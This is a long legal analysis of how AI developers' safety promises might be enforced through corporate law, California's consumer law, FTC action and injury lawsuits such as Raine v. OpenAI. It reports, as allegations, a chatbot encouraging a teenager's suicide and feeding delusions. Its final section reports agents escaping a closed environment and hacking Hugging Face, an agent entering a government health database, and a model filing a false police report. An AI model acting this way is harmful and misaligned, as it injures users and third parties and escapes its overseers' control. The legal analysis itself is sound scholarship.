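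Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law probably protects their investors from compulsory arbitration. A 2025 amendment requires companies that restrict where stockholders may bring certain claims to allow those claims in at least one Delaware court. Most lawyers took that as a ban on compulsory arbitration. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the ban doesn't cover federal securities claims, since the amendment never mentions arbitration. No court has settled the point. The dispute doesn't affect oversight suits, which a Delaware company cannot keep out of Delaware's courts. Companies may require investors to bring section 11 claims in federal rather than state court, as the law firm Davis Polk explained when Delaware's Supreme Court approved such terms in 2020.

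Texas offers companies more protection. A listed company there can require stockholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before bringing a derivative suit. At Anthropic's offer price, a 3% stake would be worth about $42 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reports that SpaceX had moved to Texas and used the state's corporate law to change its own terms, and that some investors were urging Anthropic and OpenAI not to follow. One of those investors was the New York State Common Retirement Fund, which had helped to lead the derivative suit against Boeing's directors. Anthropic could not move without its board's approval, so the Trust's directors could block a move if they held all four of their seats.

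## A consumer's lawsuit over Nike's public promises

Investors can sue over a false safety claim only if it cost them money on their shares, but customers can sue over what a company told them about its products. Until 2004, California also let anyone bring such a suit on the public's behalf. In April 1998 Marc Kasky, a labour activist in San Francisco, sued Nike over its public statements about the factories that made its shoes, though he stated in his complaint that he himself had suffered "no harm or damages whatsoever".

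Subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia made most of Nike's products. In a 1993 agreement with these subcontractors, Nike took responsibility for their compliance with local laws on wages, hours, safety and the environment. From October 1996, television and newspaper reports alleged that workers in these factories earned less than the minimum wage, worked illegal overtime and suffered physical and sexual abuse.

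Nike answered with press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors, whose departments buy many shoes. It said workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were protected from abuse. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements for a report by Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who had visited 12 factories and found no widespread mistreatment.

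Kasky alleged that these statements were false. He wanted Nike to give up the money it had made from them and to run a court-approved campaign correcting them.

### Why Nike's letters counted as advertising

Two California courts dismissed the case because they saw Nike as taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects speakers even when they get many facts wrong. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed by a 4–3 vote and treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which a state may ban if it is false or misleading.

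The majority looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, its letters were meant to reach people who bought them, and the disputed statements described its own operations. In one letter, to a newspaper editor, Nike encouraged shoppers to remember that it led the industry in improving factory conditions. The majority thought it fair to require such a speaker to be truthful because it can easily check the facts and will keep speaking in order to make a profit. Nike's opinions on globalisation remained fully protected.

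Justice Chin objected that Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual mistake while its critics could say what they liked. Justice Brown argued that Nike's labour practices were themselves the public issue, so nobody could separate the two.

AI companies could raise the same objections. But under the majority's test, "We test every model before release" would be commercial speech if it was aimed at customers, while a company's opinion that Congress should leave testing to developers would not. The point about checking facts applies especially well to AI companies because outsiders usually can't find out which tests a developer ran.

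The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003 without ruling on it. Justice Stevens explained in *Nike, Inc. v. Kasky* (2003) that the California courts had not finished with the case, that neither side had standing in federal court, and that the constitutional questions were too hard to answer before anyone had established the facts.

Justice Breyer would have decided the case, probably in Nike's favour. He was most troubled that California had given a public enforcer's power to people with no injury of their own, and feared that a "purely ideological plaintiff" would use the courts to fight political battles. The Department of Justice had also asked the court to consider whether someone could bring such a suit without having relied on the statements, bought the goods or suffered any resulting injury. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, backed Nike on free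 speech although it opposed the company over its labour practices.

### What Kasky's lawsuit achieved

Nike settled that September, before any court had decided whether it had told the truth. It paid $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a nonprofit that monitors factories and whose participating companies included Nike. The payment equaled less than an hour and a half of Nike's 1997 revenue. The Fair Labor Association (2003) expected to spend the money on monitoring, worker education and public reporting.

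The lawsuit also made Nike say less publicly. According to Breyer, before the settlement the company had withheld its annual corporate responsibility report and refused dozens of invitations to speak on the subject. *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003) reports that even after settling, Nike would not publish its 2002 report and planned to limit its public events in California.

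Lawsuits over AI safety claims could also lead developers to publish less, because a company that publishes no test results can't misstate them. But SB 53 would stop the largest developers from withdrawing their safety frameworks altogether, as Nike did with its report.

### Who can use California's law now

Kasky sued mainly under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers three kinds of business practice:

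- **Unlawful.** The practice breaks some other law.
- **Unfair.** Courts disagree about the test. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the practice's benefits, while others ask whether it offends a policy that legislators have written into law.
- **Fraudulent.** The practice is likely to deceive members of the public, whether or not the company intended to deceive them.

A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money the company took from its customers. The UCL does not provide damages, and only public prosecutors can collect penalties.

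Some lawyers abused the rule that anyone could sue by demanding settlements from large numbers of garages, restaurants and nail salons over technical violations that no customer had complained about. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have "lost money or property" as a result of the practice they are challenging. Nonprofits can sometimes qualify through money they have spent responding to the practice.

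The new rule applied to a case that James Benson had already won at trial. He had sued the lock maker Kwikset in 2000 for labelling locks "Made in U.S.A." when some contained Taiwanese screws or pins and others had been partly assembled in Mexico. The voters changed the law while the appeals were pending, so he had to show that he had lost money himself. An appeal court decided that he hadn't, because he had paid for working locks and received them.

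In the California Supreme Court's *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a five-to-two majority disagreed. It held that customers who would not have bought a product without a false label have lost money, however little, because they paid more than the product was worth to them. The majority compared such a customer to someone who buys a counterfeit Rolex that keeps perfect time. The customer must have relied on the false statement, but it need not have been the only or decisive reason for the purchase. The dissenters, quoted in a client alert by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), objected that the majority was "effectively making it easier" to sue, although voters had wanted to make it harder.

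Today Kasky would need to have bought Nike shoes partly because he believed what Nike said about its factories.

### Nonprofits that sue in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia still allows something close to Kasky's lawsuit. Its Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets a public interest organisation with a sufficient connection to consumers' interests sue on their behalf, even if the organisation itself has lost nothing. Congress created the District's local courts under a different part of the Constitution from ordinary federal courts, so the federal requirement of a concrete injury doesn't bind them. A company can try to move such a case to federal court, but a federal judge who finds that the nonprofit has no injury has to send it back.

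Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola under the act in 2021, alleging that the company presented itself as working towards sustainability while producing 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year. Coca-Cola had set public goals, such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and using at least 50% recycled material by 2030. Earth Island said that the company was not taking the steps needed to meet them. A trial judge dismissed the suit because the statements were only aspirations.

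In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal of Earth Island's suit. The judges reasoned that a stated goal can mislead people because it suggests that the company is taking, or intends to take, steps that could achieve it. The law professor Tushnet (2024) explains in *DC Court of Appeals revives greenwashing suit against Coca-Cola* that missing a goal is not enough. Earth Island would have to show that Coca-Cola never intended to do anything that could have met it.

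The court also refused to treat every vague statement as puffery. It thought consumers might well dismiss talk of being "more sustainable" as corporate jargon, but it wanted evidence of how they understood such claims. It let Earth Island rely on the combined message of the company's website, tweets and a report, even if no single customer had read them all.

This is about as favourable as American law gets for someone who wants to enforce a voluntary commitment. A D.C. nonprofit that promotes consumers' interests could sue an AI company for saying it will test every model if the company had no plan, staff or budget to do it. The nonprofit wouldn't need to find a deceived customer, because the act forbids misleading statements "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled". But the Coca-Cola ruling only let the case go forward, and Earth Island still had to prove its claims. In December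 2024 Coca-Cola replaced its 50% target for 2030 with one of 35% to 40% by 2035.

### A subscriber and an untested model

Suppose a subscriber in California pays $20 a month for a chatbot. She chose it over a rival because the developer's website said "We test every model before release", and she later learns that the developer released its newest model untested.

She has to show that she read the sentence and that it influenced her. Few subscribers have ever opened a safety framework, and she can't use the presumption that lets investors sue over documents they never read. But one subscriber who did read the sentence may be enough for a class action, because California's Supreme Court held in a 2009 case about cigarette advertising that under the UCL only the customer who leads the class must prove reliance. Since she is billed monthly, she could still say that the sentence persuaded her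 to keep paying, even if she had already subscribed when she first read it.

*Kwikset* makes it fairly easy for a paying customer to show a loss. The developer would argue that the untested model wrote emails and code as well as a tested one would have, but the court in *Kwikset* rejected a similar argument about locks that worked. People who use a free chatbot have a much harder case. Some plaintiffs in other lawsuits have argued that a company took their personal data and that the data was their property, but courts have disagreed about whether that counts as a loss. People whom the model endangers but who aren't customers have no UCL claim unless they lost money or property in some other way.

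The sentence is specific enough, because the developer either tested the model or didn't. "We put safety first" would probably be puffery in California, although a D.C. judge might leave the question to a jury. The developer could also argue that ordinary customers don't care how it tests its models. A federal ruling from March 2026 gives some support to the opposite view. xAI had asked for an injunction against a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that the judge refused, reasoning that consumers could use such information to judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI is appealing.

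A developer can change its policy only for the future, so a consumer would keep her claim for the months she paid before an announced change. The developer would face more legal risk if it weakened its framework in a long technical document and left the old sentence on its home page.

Even if she won everything, she would recover only part of her subscription fees. The injunction would matter more to the public, but a judge who found the sentence false would most naturally order the developer to stop saying it rather than start testing. To get an order requiring testing, she would need to show that releasing the model broke some other law.

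### Using the UCL to enforce SB 53

SB 53 might be that other law, if the developer's framework promised the test. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, but a subscriber might be able to treat the violation as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

California's courts have long allowed this kind of borrowing. In *Kasky* the court repeated a 1998 ruling that private plaintiffs may sue under the UCL over violations of a statute even if that statute gives them no right to sue. Proposition 64 changed who can sue under the UCL without changing which laws they can invoke. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court went further and let consumers bring a UCL claim for breaches of a federal law on bank accounts, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law.

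Legislators can prevent such claims, as California did in its consumer privacy act, under which nothing in the act may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision, and it preserves remedies under existing law. A developer would reply that legislators let only the attorney general seek the penalty because they meant to keep private lawyers away from decisions about catastrophic risk. But the subscriber would not be seeking the penalty. She has the better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

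Proposition 64 is the bigger obstacle, because it requires her to have lost money *as a result of* the violation. If she claims the developer misled her about its testing, she must still have relied on what it said. If her claim rests on the skipped test alone, she has to explain how it cost her money. In 2010 a California appeal court let a buyer sue a chain of shops that had sold a supplement containing a controlled substance, reasoning that people would not have bought a product that was illegal to sell without a prescription. SB 53 forbids the developer to break its framework, which is not quite the same as forbidding it to sell access to the model. A judge could see that difference as decisive or as a technicality.

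If she did get past it, she could ask the court to order the developer to follow its framework. But the order would require only what the framework requires, and the developer may rewrite the framework.

### The terms that subscribers accept

Many subscribers could not take these arguments to a judge because of terms they accepted when they opened an account. In 2025 OpenAI's terms required US users to settle disputes in private arbitration and barred class actions. Users could opt out within 30 days of opening the account or of a change to the arbitration terms. Microsoft's consumer terms also required arbitration for US customers. Anthropic's and Google's terms sent disputes to California courts and did not bar class actions. Companies revise these terms often, so a subscriber's rights can depend on which version she accepted.

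The US Supreme Court upheld such class-action bans in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone. California's courts had considered bans like that one unfair to consumers, but federal arbitration law overrode their view. A subscriber's claim for perhaps $240 a year is too small to bring alone, so some law firms have filed thousands of individual claims at once, which can leave a company with a large bill for arbitrators' fees. OpenAI's terms provided for arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches.

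In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot take away a customer's right to seek an injunction that mainly protects the public. OpenAI's terms allowed such requests, but only after the customer's other claims had been arbitrated. The subscriber could still ask a judge to stop OpenAI from making a false claim about testing, but first had to go through a private hearing over a few hundred dollars at most.

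A D.C. nonprofit never accepted these terms. In a brief filed in March 2026, the District of Columbia (2026) argued that an arbitration agreement cannot defeat the claim of a public interest organisation that is not a party to the agreement. The District also told the court that it relies on such organisations to supplement its own enforcement. It therefore has an interest in their lawsuits, but its argument seems right because arbitration depends on consent.

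### What public enforcers can do that customers can't

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, faces none of these obstacles. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency can act against a misleading statement without finding anyone who relied on it or lost money. The arbitration clauses that bind customers don't bind the agency.

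Soon after the White House announced the 2023 commitments, a lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the one for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC judges a statement by its overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so careful wording helps a company less than it would in a contract dispute. The companies had also repeated the commitments on their own websites, where customers could see them. The lawyer conceded that many of the commitments were vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the agency's theories.

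The act gives consumers no right to sue, and federal appeals courts refused to create one in 1973. They reasoned that Congress had given enforcement to an expert agency that could choose cases in the public interest and apply the law consistently, and that private lawsuits would undermine both aims. Breyer made much the same argument about Kasky thirty years later. The states have passed similar laws, and most of those laws let consumers sue. In California, a plaintiff can also try to sue over violations of the federal act under the UCL's ban on unlawful practices, as Benson did in his complaint against Kwikset.

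The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its 2012 privacy order. If an AI company signed such an order about its safety claims, it would be legally bound by terms it could not change on its own.

The FTC began looking at chatbots in September 2025, when it demanded information from companies that offer AI companions, including what they had told users and parents about negative effects. In October 2026 it confirmed a broader investigation. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony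 from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Subpoenas give the FTC internal records before it has accused anyone, and a subscriber could not get those records at that stage.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Users who were hurt can bring their own injury claims, which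 do not depend on a safety promise.

The states' cases concern everyday harm to users more than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address, but they rest on the same idea as Kasky's lawsuit, that a company must tell the truth about how it makes and runs its products. They could also show how specific a safety claim has to be before a court will treat it as a statement of fact.

California's attorney general could use the UCL in the same way against a developer that falsely claimed to test every model. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each deceived customer as a separate violation. Counted that way, deceiving 100,000 customers would carry a maximum penalty of $250 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

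## Injured users' lawsuits against OpenAI

A subscriber who learns that a developer skipped a promised test can recover little more than her fees. Someone injured by the model can claim far more and doesn't have to show that the developer promised anything, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A broken safety commitment can still help the injured person win.

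The leading case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. His parents say that the chatbot deepened his isolation and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

### What the Raines say OpenAI promised and changed

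Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, cites several of OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI had declared that its primary duty was to humanity. Its Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. OpenAI had also pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Jan Leike, who helped lead that research, said after resigning in May 2024 that his team had struggled to get enough computing resources.

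The Raines first accuse OpenAI of rushing the release of GPT-4o. They allege that Sam Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, moved the release up to 13 May, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI allegedly squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Much of this comes from press reports and former employees' public remarks, so the family still has to prove it with OpenAI's own records.

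The plaintiffs also say OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from a test that used longer conversations, and GPT-4o scored 73.5%. The newer test may have been harder in other ways too, but Adam Raine used the product in long conversations.

The October amendment added a more serious charge, that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users who mention self-harm:

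| Date | OpenAI's published rule |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, point them to crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation"; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content; "take extra care in risky situations"; still do not encourage or enable self-harm |

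The 2022 rule is worded more narrowly than the flat ban on discussing suicide that the family describes, and OpenAI could argue that a chatbot that refuses to talk to someone in crisis may leave them worse off. The family may have a better argument under the rule that OpenAI kept, because ChatGPT did encourage and enable self-harm if the conversations are as the complaint describes them.

### The claims and OpenAI's defence

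The Raines make seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and the other over the lack of warnings. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. Two more claims allege negligence on the same points. The other three are a UCL claim, a claim for the parents' own loss, and one for what their son suffered before he died.

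Adam's family seeks damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction that would require age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They request the injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which requires a loss of money, and they cite the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus. Without that subscription, they would have had a much weaker basis for requesting the audits.

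An OpenAI spokesperson first offered sympathy and told Fortune (2025) that the company was reviewing the filing. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had been at risk before he started using it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to bypass safeguards. It also invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

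The terms-of-use argument looks weak as a complete defence. In California, a manufacturer must allow for misuse it could foresee, and OpenAI had written rules for conversations of this kind. Section 230 also fits poorly, since ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI has a stronger argument on causation, because suicide seldom has a single cause and a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

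TIME reported that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. California requires that proof for punitive damages, but an ordinary negligence claim requires only that OpenAI should have known of the risks, and a design defect claim doesn't require proof of knowledge.

### Dozens of similar suits

By February 2026, California had enough cases to manage them together. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits, including the Raines', as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the suits share, while each family keeps its own claim.

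OpenAI supported grouping the cases, and the Raines, who had the oldest case on the list, opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 until a new judge, Ethan Schulman, took over. Schulman was still planning the litigation in July, when OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and self-harm. Plaintiffs' lawyers told him the number could reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August he approved four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee to run the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

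Private plaintiffs filed four more injury suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day eight states sued the company for misleading consumers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, from parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

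Other cases are in federal court. In one, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself blames ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. OpenAI wanted this case to wait for the state proceeding, in which his mother's estate is suing. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Altogether, OpenAI probably faced 30 to 50 private injury suits by late 2026.

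Some of the plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. In April 2026 families filed seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. Edelson PC (2026), which also represents them, says OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attacker's account eight months before the shooting and that company leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, responding to a Florida suit over a different shooting, argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. If the Tumbler Ridge allegations are true, it would be much harder for OpenAI to argue there that it could not have known.

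### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability covers products, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to classify software as a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found that few courts had ruled on the question, and that they usually seemed to count software as a product only when it was part of a physical object.

The first important ruling on a chatbot went the other way. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed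 to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review her reasoning in that case.

Conway's ruling does not bind California's courts, where judges disagreed over a similar question about social media. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case, let product claims proceed over particular features, such as weak parental controls. Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, rejected the product theory but allowed negligence claims. Plaintiffs can win under either theory, and in March 2026 verdicts in California and New Mexico state courts held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Without strict liability, plaintiffs have to prove that the company was careless, so its safety promises become more important.

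### How a promise becomes evidence

Suppose a developer said it would test every model before release, then released an untested model that injured someone. The victim's lawyer could use that statement in three ways.

In a 1968 case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own driving rules as evidence of what due care required. A developer's testing policy could likewise help a jury decide what reasonable care required, since the company evidently thought testing was worth doing.

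A company can set itself a higher standard than the law does, so breaking its own policy does not by itself prove negligence. The jury could decide that a careful developer would have released the model anyway, perhaps because it was a small update to one already tested. The victim would also have to show that a test would probably have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it. In the Raines' case, the 73.5% score suggests that longer test conversations would have exposed a weakness.

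The company's policy carries more weight if a law requires compliance with it. California presumes negligence when someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A victim could therefore argue that skipping a test promised in an SB 53 framework triggers the presumption. But SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk, so the argument would work only for disasters and would not help a family like the Raines.

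A developer that falsely says it has tested a model could be sued for misrepresentation or breach of warranty (a warranty is a seller's binding assurance about its product). In 1932 Washington's Supreme Court let a driver bring a similar claim against Ford. He had lost an eye to a splinter when a pebble broke his windscreen, which Ford's sales literature had described as shatter-proof. Victims would normally have to show that they relied on the developer's statement, which few users could do. Bystanders, such as the Tumbler Ridge families, would find it even harder. The Raines have not made a separate warranty claim.

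Plaintiffs can use a company's safety statements to show that it knew the danger, whether or not the victim had read them. OpenAI's February 2025 rules warned that ChatGPT might cause harm by "providing self-harm instructions" to someone who asked for them. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family cites both as evidence that OpenAI understood the risk and kept the product on sale, which would support punitive damages. A safety framework that describes how a model could help build a weapon would be similar evidence after an attack.

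### The argument that voluntary standards already have force

Some scholars think these rules make voluntary commitments much less voluntary than they look. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". Their main example is the voluntary risk management framework published by a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

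They point out that courts judge a company by reasonable practice and not only by what its industry usually does. In a 1932 case a tugboat company was liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, although most tugs then had none. A radio was cheap and the cargo valuable. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later put the test as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

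$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. An AI developer therefore could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals also skip tests.

Kierans and colleagues are right that the standards matter in court, but "force" is a strong word for their effect. A jury can weigh a standard as evidence, but only after someone has been hurt. One company's policy is also weaker evidence than a practice most of the industry follows, and a defendant could cite the companies' uneven scores in the study by Wang and colleagues to argue that no custom had formed.

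### Whether liability discourages promises

The objection to using a company's rules against it is old. In 1898 Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to let a streetcar company's rules for its drivers count against it, reasoning that otherwise a company would be worse off the more carefully it wrote its rules. That would give companies a reason not to write rules. Virginia's courts also long excluded such rules.

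The cases against OpenAI lend some support to the objection. The 73.5% score and the warning about long conversations come from documents that OpenAI chose to publish. The Tumbler Ridge families can say that OpenAI knew about the attacker because it monitors accounts and has staff review the ones it flags. A lawyer concerned only with liability might advise OpenAI to publish and monitor less.

California's Supreme Court answered a similar objection in 1974. International Harvester had switched to a stronger metal after a gearbox in one of its vehicles failed, and it argued that using the change against it would discourage manufacturers from making improvements. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits. This reply works well for testing, since a developer that tests less will injure more people, but less well for publishing,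 because a developer can test thoroughly and keep quiet about it.

Kierans and colleagues reply that documentation protects responsible companies. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of safety governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. The same should be true of AI up to a point, and records of many long test conversations might have been OpenAI's best evidence against the Raines. But a regulator requires nuclear operators to keep many of these records, so they can't protect themselves by not keeping them.

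Liability probably does little to discourage safety work, but it gives companies a reason to promise less and describe their work vaguely, within the limits SB 53 sets. Keeping company rules out of court, as Minnesota does, would protect candour but deprive injured people of some of their best evidence.

### Why lawyers take these cases

Injured people and their lawyers can gain money by enforcing a safety commitment, while most others who might enforce one have little to gain financially. Edelson PC works on full contingency, so clients pay nothing unless they win, in which case the firm takes a share. The firm was part of the team behind a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic over copyrighted books, so it can afford to wait for years. A family can sue without a special relationship with the company or a minimum stake.

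Injured users' lawyers can also get evidence that outsiders cannot. The lawyers who asked for the California cases to be coordinated expected to go through terabytes of data and question executives under oath. If the judge lets them, they could find out what tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4o that week in May 2024 and who decided those tests were enough. But courts often keep such documents confidential before trial, and most injury cases settle. The Raines' request for quarterly audits would be especially likely to be dropped in a settlement, because a company may prefer to pay more money and keep control of its product. A lawyer paid a share of the money would have little financial reason to object, though the family might.

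The injured person must also connect the injury to one company's model. The Raines found the conversations on their son's devices. But if a criminal uses AI to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Injury law is much less useful against the catastrophes that safety frameworks were written to prevent. Someone who only fears an AI disaster has no injury to sue over. The threat of later lawsuits could still make companies careful, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

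Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, so it would be negligent to skip a $500 million precaution that would remove the risk. But a developer worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was at the time of Musk's trial, can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only about $85 million. On financial grounds alone, it would skip the precaution. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses, and a large enough catastrophe might leave victims with no working court.

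The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for this risk in advance through lawsuits over smaller harms. If a model caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the jury could add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that was avoided. A developer that skipped its promised tests would then owe large damages after a near miss. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and it would still apply only after someone had been hurt.

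## Two 2026 lawsuits, one to stop AI development and one against slowing it

Injury law helps only after someone has been harmed. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to prevent a catastrophe by forbidding five leading AI developers from building AI systems more capable than those they already had. Eight weeks earlier, subscribers had sued four of those developers in federal court for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development.

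The nonprofits use executives' warnings about AI as evidence that their companies must stop developing it, and the subscribers accuse the companies of making an illegal safety commitment to one another, so neither case rests mainly on a broken promise.

### The order the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI, under the UCL, the California law that Marc Kasky used against Nike. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

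- using AI to build more capable AI, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build AI that matches or far surpasses people;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

A claim under the UCL's ban on unlawful practices must rest on a violation of another law, and no American statute appears to forbid building a superintelligence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits instead argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In California a nuisance is anything that injures health or interferes with people's use of their property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people. Private parties can normally sue over a public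 nuisance only if it has harmed them in some special way. Suing under the UCL may let the nonprofits avoid that rule.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), their proposed order would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

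Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with an incident from July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for days. The nonprofits also say that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers these incidents a stronger basis for the suit than the complaint's other grievances. OpenAI acknowledged the July escape, and Hugging Face published its own findings.

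### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits argue that the AI companies' statements are true, whereas Kasky had to argue that Nike's were false. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
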